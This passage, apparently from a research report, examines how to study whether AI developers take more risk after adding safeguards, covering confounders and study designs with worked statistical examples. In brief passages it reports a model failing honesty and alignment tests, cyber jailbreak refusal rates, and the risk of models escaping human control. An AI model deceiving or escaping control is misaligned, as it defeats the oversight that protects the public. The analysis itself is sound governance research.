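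A study of risk compensation tries to measure how a safety measure affects the risk a developer then takes. Capability growth, competition, and shocks such as a serious incident are confounders in the strict sense because they affect both safety measures and risk-taking. Causation can also run backward, from planned risk to safety measures, most clearly in planned conditional release, because a developer that intends to release a stronger model will build safeguards for it.

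Other problems aren't strictly confounders but can mislead a study just as badly. A disclosure law changes the records that a study uses to measure conduct. Developers may react to a rule before it takes effect. One developer's safeguard may change what its rivals do, which makes them a poor comparison group. The industry as a whole can also become more dangerous when careless developers gain customers, even if no developer changes its conduct.

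### Capability growth

A model that reaches a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards, and it is also more dangerous to release. Over a series of releases, safeguards and danger will therefore rise together even if the developer never becomes less careful. Unless a study controls for capability, this pattern will look like risk compensation.

OpenAI's releases in 2026 followed this pattern. In February it deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, and it says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since. In September it released GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to jailbreak models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. So better safeguards and a more dangerous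 model reached the public together, and OpenAI says it strengthened the safeguards because of the danger.

The bias reverses if the study measures delay. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It then added monitoring and delayed parts of the model's development and release. Greater capability led to both the added safeguards and the later release, so researchers comparing release dates could wrongly conclude that safeguards make developers more willing to wait.

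Comparing only releases of equal capability can hide the effect the study is looking for. Suppose better safeguards lead a developer to release a model that scores 80 on a test of dangerous ability, when it would otherwise have released one that scores 60. If the researcher compares this model only with others that score 80, the comparison will not show this compensation for the safeguards. The researcher should instead adjust for what the developer could have released before it chose the safeguards, such as the score of its best internal model at the time, and treat the capability of the released model as an outcome.

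Outsiders rarely know how a developer's private models score on tests. The developer's best public model is a rough substitute, but the private models may be well ahead of it. Tests also can't measure improvement beyond a perfect score. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks, so that test could not distinguish Astra from a stronger successor.

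### Competition

After a rival's launch, a developer may rush out its own model with less testing and weaker safeguards. Weaker safeguards would then coincide with more risk-taking, which would make safeguards seem to encourage caution and hide any risk compensation. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that a reputation for safety can also attract customers. A company under pressure might therefore add visible safeguards while rushing the release, which would look like risk compensation even though competition caused both.

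In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its testers just days to evaluate new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the account to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, and that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI may have needed less time by 2025 because it had better testing tools. Still, people involved in the testing were describing the effect of this confounder, competitive pressure.

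Launch dates alone are weaker evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, a few weeks after Google's Gemini 3 Pro led OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to declare a "code red". Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). OpenAI could hardly have built the model in those few weeks, but it could have brought the launch forward.

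Competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty, as reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

To reduce bias from competitive pressure, a researcher can record rivals' launches and how far each developer trails the leader, then compare the same developer's decisions under more and less pressure. Year effects, which worked well in studies of seat belt laws, control only for pressure that all developers feel equally, so they would miss the extra pressure on a company that has just lost the lead or heard about a rival's unreleased model.

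### Clauses that refer to rivals' models

Under some safety frameworks, a rival's conduct can directly affect a developer's safeguards. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organizations that had published a framework by October 2025 considered, explicitly or implicitly, how much risk their models added to the risk competitors' models already posed.

| Developer and date of framework | What a rival's model could change |
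|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI could lower its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It may adjust security if public models with weaker security have similar capabilities |
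| Meta, February 2025 | A model is past the critical threshold only if the feared scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft and Amazon, February 2025 | They judge a model by what it adds to existing tools, which may include rivals' models |

Under its own conditions, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta's definition is the hardest for a coder to apply, because a model could fall below the threshold just by another company releasing a similar one.

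A developer may invoke a clause that lets it weaken safeguards when a similar model is already available without them. If anything, it is then responding to worse safety elsewhere, not compensating for better safety. Williams and colleagues doubt the argument for these clauses, which is that weaker safeguards add little danger in that situation. For deliberate misuse, the argument holds only if criminals know about the riskier model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing by combining the two. Accidents such as bad health advice increase with the number of people exposed. And if each of two models has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, having both nearly doubles the chance that at least one will escape. A study should therefore record when a developer invokes such a clause, and should not assume that the resulting change is harmless.

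### The loosening of commitments in early 2026

Anthropic's May 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy kept the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this promise with plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It now commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

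In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, which it found feasible at a reasonable cost and kept improving. Nine months later, it weakened its promise to stop development. A careless researcher could easily mistake this sequence for risk compensation.

But Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons when it announced the change: its tests often could not settle whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it expected some safeguards for future models to be very hard for one company to achieve. An executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. None of these reasons was that better safeguards had made the models safe enough for Anthropic to relax. On biological risk, Anthropic wrote that it could no longer make a strong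 argument that the danger from a given model was low. Companies don't always give all their reasons, but on this evidence competition, politics and poor tests explain the change better than compensation does.

The new wording may also exaggerate how much Anthropic's conduct changed. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog, raises the possibility that the company was already relying on its own judgment of what was reasonable. If so, a coder who compared the old and new texts would record a large increase in risk-taking even though the company's decisions had hardly changed.

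In April 2026, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. This counts against the idea that competition pushed the whole industry toward weaker commitments. A researcher could also compare it with Anthropic's change, though the comparison would cover only two companies and two documents.

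### Common shocks

A serious incident can change safeguards and conduct at the same time. After its security incident in July 2026, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly, expanded its monitoring and paused some training. A study of the new monitoring would find that it came with less risk-taking, although the incident had prompted both. On August 28, with new safety requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused. A study that began in mid-August would find that stronger safeguards were followed by more risk-taking. That could be risk compensation, a planned restart, or a return to normal after a scare, as with racing drivers after Dale Earnhardt's death.

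Even the cause of the pause is hard to isolate, because the incident and the growth in capability came within weeks of each other. Fortune (2026) reported that the pause followed the incident, but OpenAI also cited early evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level and rapid progress in its internal research.

Comparing OpenAI with other developers would remove only the part of the shock that they all shared. OpenAI was at the center of the incident and probably reacted most, but its rivals were affected too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing support for slowing down in the weeks that followed.

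Government pressure can hide risk compensation by making releases more cautious than a developer would choose. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI had made GPT-5.6's safeguards significantly more robust. Anyone who knew about the safeguards but not the request could conclude that OpenAI had become more careful as its safeguards improved.

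Pressure can also lead developers to loosen their safeguards. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk. Other developers may have learned that they can lose contracts by restricting how their models are used.

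The evidence on financing is much weaker. Investors may want faster growth, which encourages early releases, but they may also want protection from lawsuits and scandals, which encourages safeguards. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic drops flagship safety pledge to keep pace with rivals* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy in February as it secured $30 billion in new funding. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that in June the company called for slower AI development while filing confidentially to go public. The two cases suggest opposite effects, and neither shows that financing influenced Anthropic's decisions.

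Shocks have dates, so a researcher can exclude the months around an incident or a share sale and check whether the result still holds. But with so few releases, there may be little left to analyze. For example, excluding every affected month would remove almost all of OpenAI's record for the summer of 2026.

### Disclosure laws

A law that requires developers to report their tests can change how much they report more than how much they test. Suppose a developer runs 10 red-teaming exercises a year and reports 5. A new law requires it to report them all, and the next year it runs 8 and reports 8. A researcher relying on the reports would see a 60 percent increase and conclude that the law made the developer more thorough, although the developer actually ran 20 percent fewer exercises.

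Whether testing rose or fell depends on what share of its exercises the developer reported before the law. If it reported all of them, it ran only 5, and the increase to 8 is real. If it reported less than 5/8 of them, or 62.5 percent, it ran more than 8, and testing fell. A researcher who can't establish whether the share was above or below 62.5 percent can't tell whether the developer did more testing or less.

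If a law makes developers report harmful incidents they used to keep private, the count rises and the law appears to have made them reckless, just as better injury logs can make an inspected factory look more dangerous. The same law could therefore hide real risk compensation in the testing data while creating a false appearance of it in the incident data.

Disclosure rules are changing quickly. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic says voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped shape these requirements. Companies also change their own reporting rules. Since July 2026, an Anthropic risk report may describe its models and activities as they stood up to 30 days before publication. A report published on September 30 could therefore omit a change that Anthropic made to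 a safeguard on September 10, and a researcher coding the reports without knowing this rule might date the change to the next report, months later.

More reporting alone does not solve the problem, because the developer still chooses much of what to report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic's new risk reports still rely on the company's own account. The best remedy is a record that the law does not affect, such as invoices from outside testers or logs of computing time. If such records cover the years before the law, the researcher can use them to count the exercises the developer never reported.

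### Anticipation of a coming rule

Developers usually know about a rule before it takes effect. Suppose a company plans one release in December and one in January, and a rule requiring longer tests starts on January 1. If the company moves the January release to December to avoid the rule, it makes two releases in December and none in January. Someone comparing the two months could wrongly conclude that the rule prevented releases, when it only caused one to happen earlier and with less testing.

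A company might install required safeguards in September, before the requirement takes effect in January, and start taking more risks in October. A study that compares the months just before January with those just after would count most of the increase in risk-taking in the "before" period and find little or no change.

Companies can change their behavior before a model is known to have crossed a threshold in their own rules, so a study that dates these changes by the crossing would date them too late. Anthropic rewrote its policy before its models reached the higher capability levels at which the old requirements would have been hardest to meet. It explained that if a responsible developer paused, the most careless ones could set the pace, and acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It has also moved early in the cautious direction, releasing Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards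 in May 2025 while it was still determining whether the model had definitely passed the threshold for them.

The usual remedy is to measure from when developers first learn of the rule, and to examine the period before it takes effect separately. This works for a sudden measure, such as the government's request about GPT-5.6, but less well for a law that legislators debate and amend for a year, since developers may begin to prepare at any point.

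### Spillover to rivals

A safeguard at one company can change conduct at another, just as New York's seat belt law could have changed habits in New Jersey. This is especially true in an industry with a handful of leading developers who study each other's policies. Suppose a new safeguard leads developer A to take 10 percent more risk. Rival B, whose risk-taking would otherwise have stayed the same, copies the safeguard and takes 6 percent more risk. Comparing the two would put the safeguard's effect at 4 percentage points instead of 10.

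Copying of this sort seems common. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies have since introduced similar classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic says its policy encouraged this, but it has an interest in that interpretation, and public concern at the time could have prompted all three companies to act. Either way, the rivals' behavior is a poor guide to what would have happened without the policy.

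Anthropic's rules now provide for some spillover. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay. When it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to delay its highly capable models until it at least matches their overall reduction in risk. Such reactions would bias a comparison the other way. If A still takes 10 percent more risk but B reacts by taking 5 percent less, the measured difference is 15 points, which overstates A's compensation by half.

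Weaker commitments may spread too. In its analysis of the February policy, GovAI raises the concern that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own. Williams and colleagues say this could happen suddenly, if one company's departure triggers many others, or slowly, through a series of increases in risk that each look small. In the slow case, a study comparing companies could find no difference between them at any point, even as the whole industry became more dangerous.

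A researcher can reduce spillover by choosing a comparison group that competes less directly with the developer, or by measuring effects before rivals have time to react. But a developer far from the frontier faces different dangers and incentives, and the developer being studied may take as long to respond as its rivals do. Treating the whole industry as one unit avoids spillover but leaves no comparison group, a problem Peltzman also faced.

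### Composition of the industry

Average risk can rise because users move between developers. Suppose a careful developer's models cause 1 harmful incident per million conversations and a careless one's cause 5. If the careful developer has 80 percent of the conversations, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8 per million. Now suppose only the careful developer adopts a new safeguard, which prevents no incidents but annoys users, and that developer's share drops to 60 percent. The average rises 44 percent, to 2.6 per million, although neither developer has changed how much risk it takes in each conversation.

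If a safeguard drives users from a careful developer to a less careful one, an industry-wide study would count the additional harm as compensation. The harm is real, and anyone assessing the safeguard should include it, but it needs a different remedy than compensation does. A rule that applied to both developers might help, but persuading the careful developer to be more careful would not, and might drive away more users.

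The military dispute shows how quickly business can move between developers. According to Axios, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for classified networks within hours of the government cutting off Anthropic. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves too much room for surveillance, so it is debatable whether the work went to a less careful supplier. Ordinary customers moved toward Anthropic, whose app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after its refusal. If safety attracts enough users, the shift in market share toward careful developers will hide risk compensation rather than look like it.

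A researcher with data on each developer's use and incidents can correct for the change in shares by recalculating the average with the original shares. In the example, this gives 1.8 in both periods, so the researcher attributes the remaining 0.8 to the change in shares. A developer that enters the market after the safeguard appears has no original share, so the researcher should report its contribution separately.

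### Which problems are hardest to remove

For a study based on public data, a reasonable order, from hardest to easiest, is:

1. **Capability growth.** It affects every release, it drives both safeguards and danger, and a researcher who adjusts for it carelessly will remove the compensation too.
2. **Spillover.** There are too few frontier developers to find a comparison group that takes no notice of the others.
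3. **Competition.** Rivals' launches are public, but the pressure that managers feel and what they know about unreleased models are not.
4. **Disclosure.** Public records cannot reveal how many tests a developer left out, though its internal records could.
5. **Common shocks.** Most have known dates and some affect developers unequally, but several can fall in the same few months.
6. **Anticipation.** Researchers can often find out when a rule became public and look for changes before it took effect.
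7. **Composition.** Once a researcher has each developer's figures, only the arithmetic remains.

The order of these confounders would change if researchers could randomly assign a safeguard to some releases and not others. With enough releases, random assignment would remove the bias from capability, competition and outside shocks. Spillover would then rank first, because rivals can copy or react to a safeguard even if it was randomly assigned.

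## Designs that could use public data on AI developers

System cards, safety frameworks and testers' reports contain enough information for a researcher to try the comparisons that worked for seat belts, brakes and inspections. The main difficulty is that there are few developers to compare. Seat belt researchers had 50 states and the District of Columbia, while Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

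### Developers that adopt a measure at different times

Developers have introduced safety frameworks and classifiers against biological weapons in different months, much as states passed seat belt laws in different years. A researcher could compare the change in conduct at an early adopter with the change over the same months at developers that had not yet adopted the measure. The outcomes would come from coding sheets, and control variables could come from the research organization Epoch AI's public database of revenue, funding, staff and computing power at many of the leading companies.

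The key assumption is again parallel trends. This was plausible for seat belt laws because politics determined when most of them passed, but a developer usually adds a classifier because its models are becoming dangerous. The first developer to add one probably had the most capable model, and it may have hurried to release that model because it would bring in more customers. Its testing time would then have fallen faster than its rivals' even if it had not added a classifier.

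The comparison also has to stop when the last developer adopts the safety measure. Seat belt laws took more than a decade to spread, but if six developers all add a classifier within eight months and each releases a model every three months, even the last adopter provides only two or three releases for comparison.

Release timing and red-teaming depth are the natural outcomes to measure with this design. A study of classifiers could also use capability thresholds, but a study of frameworks could not, because a developer usually has no published thresholds until it publishes a framework.

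The design provides weak evidence of cause and effect because capability growth drives the adoption dates and rivals may react to the first adopter. It is still worth using to describe what happened. If no developer's conduct loosened after adoption, large risk compensation would become somewhat less likely.

### One developer before and after a dated safeguard

A researcher who can't find suitable rivals for comparison can follow a single developer over time. Anthropic, for instance, introduced stronger safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 and published system cards both before and after. The key assumption is that the developer's earlier trend would have continued without the safeguard.

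The estimated effect of a safeguard can depend heavily on the baseline used. In an invented example, a developer's last four releases before a new safeguard took 70, 62, 58 and 50 days from first testable version to launch, and the first release afterwards takes 40. That is 20 days less than the earlier average of 60. But the interval was already shrinking by about 6 days per release, and a straight line through the four points predicts 44 days for the fifth, only 4 more than it took. Better automated testing could explain even that difference.

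Several early studies of seat belt laws relied on trends like this or on a single policy change, and Anderson and colleagues consider the later comparisons of many states more credible. An AI developer is harder to study this way than a state, because its product can change radically in a year. Capability growth is therefore the confounder most likely to invalidate this design, and an incident in the same month as the safeguard would be nearly as bad.

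The design suits release timing best, since a developer may launch several models a year. Thresholds change too rarely to have a trend, but the developer's own explanation of a change may be more useful. Under California's SB 53 (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025), a large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the developer wrote that better safeguards had made a higher threshold acceptable, that would be direct evidence that the safeguards prompted the change. If it did not mention safeguards, that would prove little, because although the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company carries out its framework, it does not clearly require the company to list every reason for changing it.

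Before-and-after figures can show when a developer's conduct changed. To learn why, a researcher needs documents like these justifications.

### Unprotected outcomes inside one developer

A study of biology classifiers could use manipulation the way seat belt studies used pedestrian deaths, as a harm the safety measure doesn't directly prevent. A biology classifier does nothing to stop a model from writing manipulative messages, so a developer that tests less for manipulation after improving its biology safeguards may be compensating.

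The researcher would record red-teaming depth in an area that the biology safeguards do not cover, before and after those safeguards improve, and preferably in the same area at a developer whose biology safeguards did not change. Risk compensation could make testing in that area less thorough if managers feel reassured about the model as a whole. This design will not detect risk compensation if managers relax only about biology.

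Less testing in the uncovered area is a sign of compensation only if reassurance is the only way the biology safeguard could have reduced it. In practice, the two areas may share a testing budget, so testing can fall without compensation. Suppose a developer has 1,000 hours of expert testing for each release, and a new biology classifier takes 200 extra hours to test. Managers free up those hours by cutting testing in the other areas proportionally. At a second developer, the classifier needs no extra testing, but managers feel reassured by it and order less testing elsewhere.

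| Hours of testing | Before | Fixed budget | Reassured managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 400 | 600 | 400 |
| Cybersecurity | 400 | 267 | 267 |
| Manipulation | 200 | 133 | 133 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

Testing for manipulation falls by a third at both developers, but nobody at the first has become more willing to take risks. A researcher could tell the two apart in this example from the total number of hours, but that won't always work, because reassured managers could also spend the hours they save on something else.

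A cut in manipulation testing caused by a tight budget should ease once testers have finished with the new classifier, while a cut caused by reassurance should last or grow. The researcher can also look at releases for which the developer expanded its biology tests but left the safeguards alone, since those tests use up testers' hours without adding protection. If manipulation testing shrinks just as much for those releases, the budget is the more likely explanation, unless the biology results were themselves reassuring.

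The public loses some protection whether the cause is a tight budget or overconfident managers, but the remedies differ. Hiring more testers would ease the first problem but might do nothing about the second.

Researchers need to choose the uncovered area carefully. A developer that improved its account bans or general refusal training at the same time as its biology classifier may have protected the other areas too. Cybersecurity is a poor choice for 2026 because models' hacking ability grew so fast that developers had a separate reason to test it more.

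SB 53 provides some of the data by requiring large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model and state how far outside evaluators were involved. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from control. These count only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Most manipulation by people using a model falls outside the definition, so developers may disclose nothing about it. Loss of control may be the best area to study, because developers must report on it and a biology classifier offers little protection against it.

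This is the most promising public-data design for studying red-teaming depth. Its main weakness is that system cards have no standard way of reporting testers' hours by area, and a researcher needs those hours to rule out a shared budget.

### Legal cutoffs

When a law applies only above a certain size, researchers can also use regression discontinuity, which compares companies just above the cutoff with those just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike and companies cannot choose which side they fall on, a difference in conduct at the cutoff is an effect of the law.

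SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, contains the same two figures and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). So does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

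Few frontier developers have revenue near the cutoff. The laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, so Google DeepMind is far above it regardless of what its own models earn. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier version of the bill, puts the cost of one training run at the computing cutoff in the high tens of millions of dollars. A company that can pay for such runs usually has large revenue or a rich parent company. The exceptions are start-ups funded by investors. If one of them earned $450 million and another earned $550 million, the study would compare only two companies, and any difference could come from their managers.

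Researchers would struggle to use the computing threshold because developers often keep the necessary figures private. *SB 53 FAQs* names only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained models above it. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* counts three models, while Brookings writes that no current model comes close. These accounts can't all be right, and none reliably shows which models are above the threshold in late 2026.

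Lobbying also partly shaped the thresholds. California legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly committee analysis *SB 53*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York then replaced its computing-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue figure. California must review its definitions every year, according to the National Law Review, so the threshold may change again.

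Following one company as it crosses the $500 million line would not solve the problem, because such a company is usually growing fast. It has more customers and more money than a year earlier, and probably a more capable model, and any of these could change how much risk it takes.

An Illinois audit rule may eventually help. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that annual independent audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Companies that qualify later will have their own start dates, so over several years the rule could produce the kind of staggered adoption that made seat belt laws so useful to study, but only among these newcomers.

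The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, to identify general-purpose models that may pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI. More models probably lie near this threshold, but they are unlikely to be frontier models. A company can also plan a training run to stop just short of it. If an unusually large number of models fell slightly below 10^25, models on either side of the threshold would no longer be comparable.

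The cutoffs therefore can't be used to study today's frontier developers. If enough companies ever had revenue near the cutoff, the design would work better for studying thresholds and red-teaming depth, which the laws address directly, than for studying release timing.

### Legal dates

The state laws start at different times, which looks more promising. Besides the California and New York dates, Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from January 2027 and to publish safety frameworks from January 2028. But developers usually offer the same model in every state, whereas a driver in 1985 was in either New York or New Jersey. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the three laws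 cover "effectively, any major frontier developer in the world".

California's law began to apply to all the leading developers on the same day, and New York's will soon give the same companies largely the same duties. So a researcher would have to predict what the whole industry would have done without California's law, as Peltzman did for American drivers.

The EU's rules have the same problem. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine companies until August 2, 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to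 Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The year between the start of the duties and the start of enforcement could help separate the effect of a rule from the effect of a threatened fine, but the dates were the same for every company, and OpenAI announced its training pause in the same month that enforcement began.

The California and New York legislatures both noted that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires frameworks should change more at companies that had none, so researchers could still compare those companies with the early adopters. But companies that waited for a law were probably less cautious to begin with, and there are very few of them.

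The laws could also affect thresholds in a way that only looks like compensation. California and New York require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and a breach in New York can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to promise less, and a coder would then record a raised threshold shortly after a safety law took effect. Anthropic weakened its main commitment in February 2026, the month after California's law came into force, but the dates alone don't show whether the law played a part.

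Even a clean comparison would not provide an offset ratio, for the same reason that the studies of factory inspections could not.

Congress may remove the differences between states. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws.

The laws are more useful as a source of data than of comparisons. Reports under SB 53 must include each model's release date and the extent of outside evaluation, which would help measure release timing and red-teaming depth. They can't show whether the law changed either one, because no such reports were required before it.

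### Instruments

An instrument would have to strengthen or weaken a developer's safeguards without affecting its release plans in any other way. Seat belt laws served as a similar instrument for belt use, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for AI.

A safeguard technique that a university publishes would work better than cheaper chips or the resignation of a senior safety researcher. Its publication date has little to do with any company's launch calendar, although every developer can read the paper on the same day. Cheaper chips would not work because they reduce the cost of training a new model as well as the cost of running a classifier. The resignation would not work if the researcher left in protest at a planned release.

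A researcher could use a delay outside the company's control, such as a fire at a firm that supplies a classifier, to study how a developer responds to feeling more or less safe, unless the developer planned a conditional release. If the developer has promised not to launch without the classifier, the fire postpones the launch directly, and the researcher learns nothing about that response. This problem is worst for the developers that follow their frameworks most strictly.

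A court order might provide a better test. Suppose a judge in a copyright case orders one developer to keep its conversation logs for a year. The logs would make it easier for the developer to detect misuse, and the case would have nothing to do with release dates.

Suppose the share of misuse that the developer detects rises from 60 to 70 percent, and the developer, reassured, releases its next model 3 days sooner. The estimated effect is 3 days divided by 10 percentage points, or 0.3 days sooner per point. If complying with the order also keeps engineers busy and delays the model by 2 days, the release comes only 1 day sooner, and the estimate falls to 0.1 days per point.

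The error is much worse if the order barely affects the safeguard. If detection rises by only 2 points, compensation brings the release forward by 0.6 days, but the 2-day delay makes it 1.4 days late overall. The researcher would conclude that each point of extra detection delays a release by 0.7 days, when extra detection actually brings the release forward.

Such an order would also affect only one developer, and only once. Instruments would work better for studying red-teaming in areas the safeguard does not cover than for studying release timing, because frameworks tie releases closely to safeguards. No credible instrument seems to be available in public data yet.

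### What six developers can show

Even without confounders, these comparisons could show differences by chance because they include only a few developers. Suppose three of six developers adopt a safeguard, and all three then cut their testing time by more than any of the others. In a permutation test, the researcher calculates how often a result at least that extreme would occur if the safeguard had no effect and any three developers were equally likely to adopt it.

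There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, and only one of them selects the three that cut testing the most. The one-sided p-value is therefore 1/20, or 5 percent, and it cannot be lower however large the effect is. If one of the other developers had cut its testing by more than one of the adopters did, the p-value would be at least 2/20. A two-sided test, which also allows for safeguards making developers more careful, has a minimum p-value of 2/20.

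If only one of the six developers adopts the safeguard, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 17 percent. With four adopters among eight developers, it would be 1/70. If all six adopt on different dates, there are 720 possible orders, so the minimum drops to 1/720. But that figure is meaningful only if every order was equally likely, which isn't the case if the developer with the most dangerous model tends to adopt first.

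A power calculation shows how large an effect must be for a study to have a good chance of detecting it. Suppose the time from first testable version to release has a standard deviation of 40 days, an invented figure, and each group has 12 releases, four from each of three developers. If all the releases were independent, the standard error of the difference between the group means would be 40 × √(2/12), or 16.3 days. The effect would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 46 days, for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level.

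Releases from one developer are not independent, because the same managers and testers work on them. If the correlation between releases is 0.3, the variance increases by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.9. The standard error then increases to 22.5 days, and the smallest detectable effect to about 63 days. Anderson and colleagues adjusted similarly for repeated observations of the same state when they redid Cohen and Einav's analysis.

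Even 63 days is optimistic, because the multiplier of 2.8 comes from the normal distribution, which works well for large samples. With only six developers, a multiplier of about 3.7 is more appropriate, which raises the smallest detectable effect to roughly 84 days.

Actual intervals may be shorter than that. The documented minimum was 47 days for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 22 days for GPT-6.2 Astra. If the actual intervals are not much longer than these minimums, a developer could skip testing altogether and the study might still not detect it. A statistically insignificant result would therefore be very weak evidence that developers do not compensate.

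Waiting for more releases would help only a little. Even with unlimited releases from each of the six developers, the smallest detectable effect would not fall below about 50 days (again using 2.8), because lasting differences between the companies would remain. A difference-in-differences design would remove those differences, and could detect an effect of about 54 days with four releases before the safeguard and four after it at each developer, 48 in all.

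The table gives a verdict on each design, based on the public data available in December 2026.

| Design | Key assumption | Best suited to | Most serious problem | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers adopting at different times | Conduct would have changed equally without the measure | Release timing, red-teaming depth | Capability growth sets the adoption dates | Worth trying as a description, weak on causes |
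| One developer before and after | The earlier trend would have continued | Release timing | Capability growth | Can date a change but not explain it |
| Unprotected outcomes | Only reassurance links the two areas | Red-teaming depth | A shared testing budget | Most promising, if hours by area are available |
| Legal cutoffs | Companies on either side are alike | Thresholds, red-teaming depth | Hardly any developers near the line | Unusable for current frontier developers |
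| Legal dates | The industry's conduct without the law is predictable | Thresholds, red-teaming depth | Most developers are covered at once, and disclosure changes too | Poor for comparison, useful for data |
| Instruments | The instrument affects conduct only through safeguards | Red-teaming in uncovered areas | Planned conditional release | No credible candidate yet |

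## Studies that need the cooperation of developers or regulators

Public documents describe what a developer released, but rarely what it would have released with weaker safeguards. The managers who decide what to release have some idea, and a researcher who works with them can ask. A regulator can also choose at random which releases get closer scrutiny, something no outside researcher can do.

### Writing down the plan before the results

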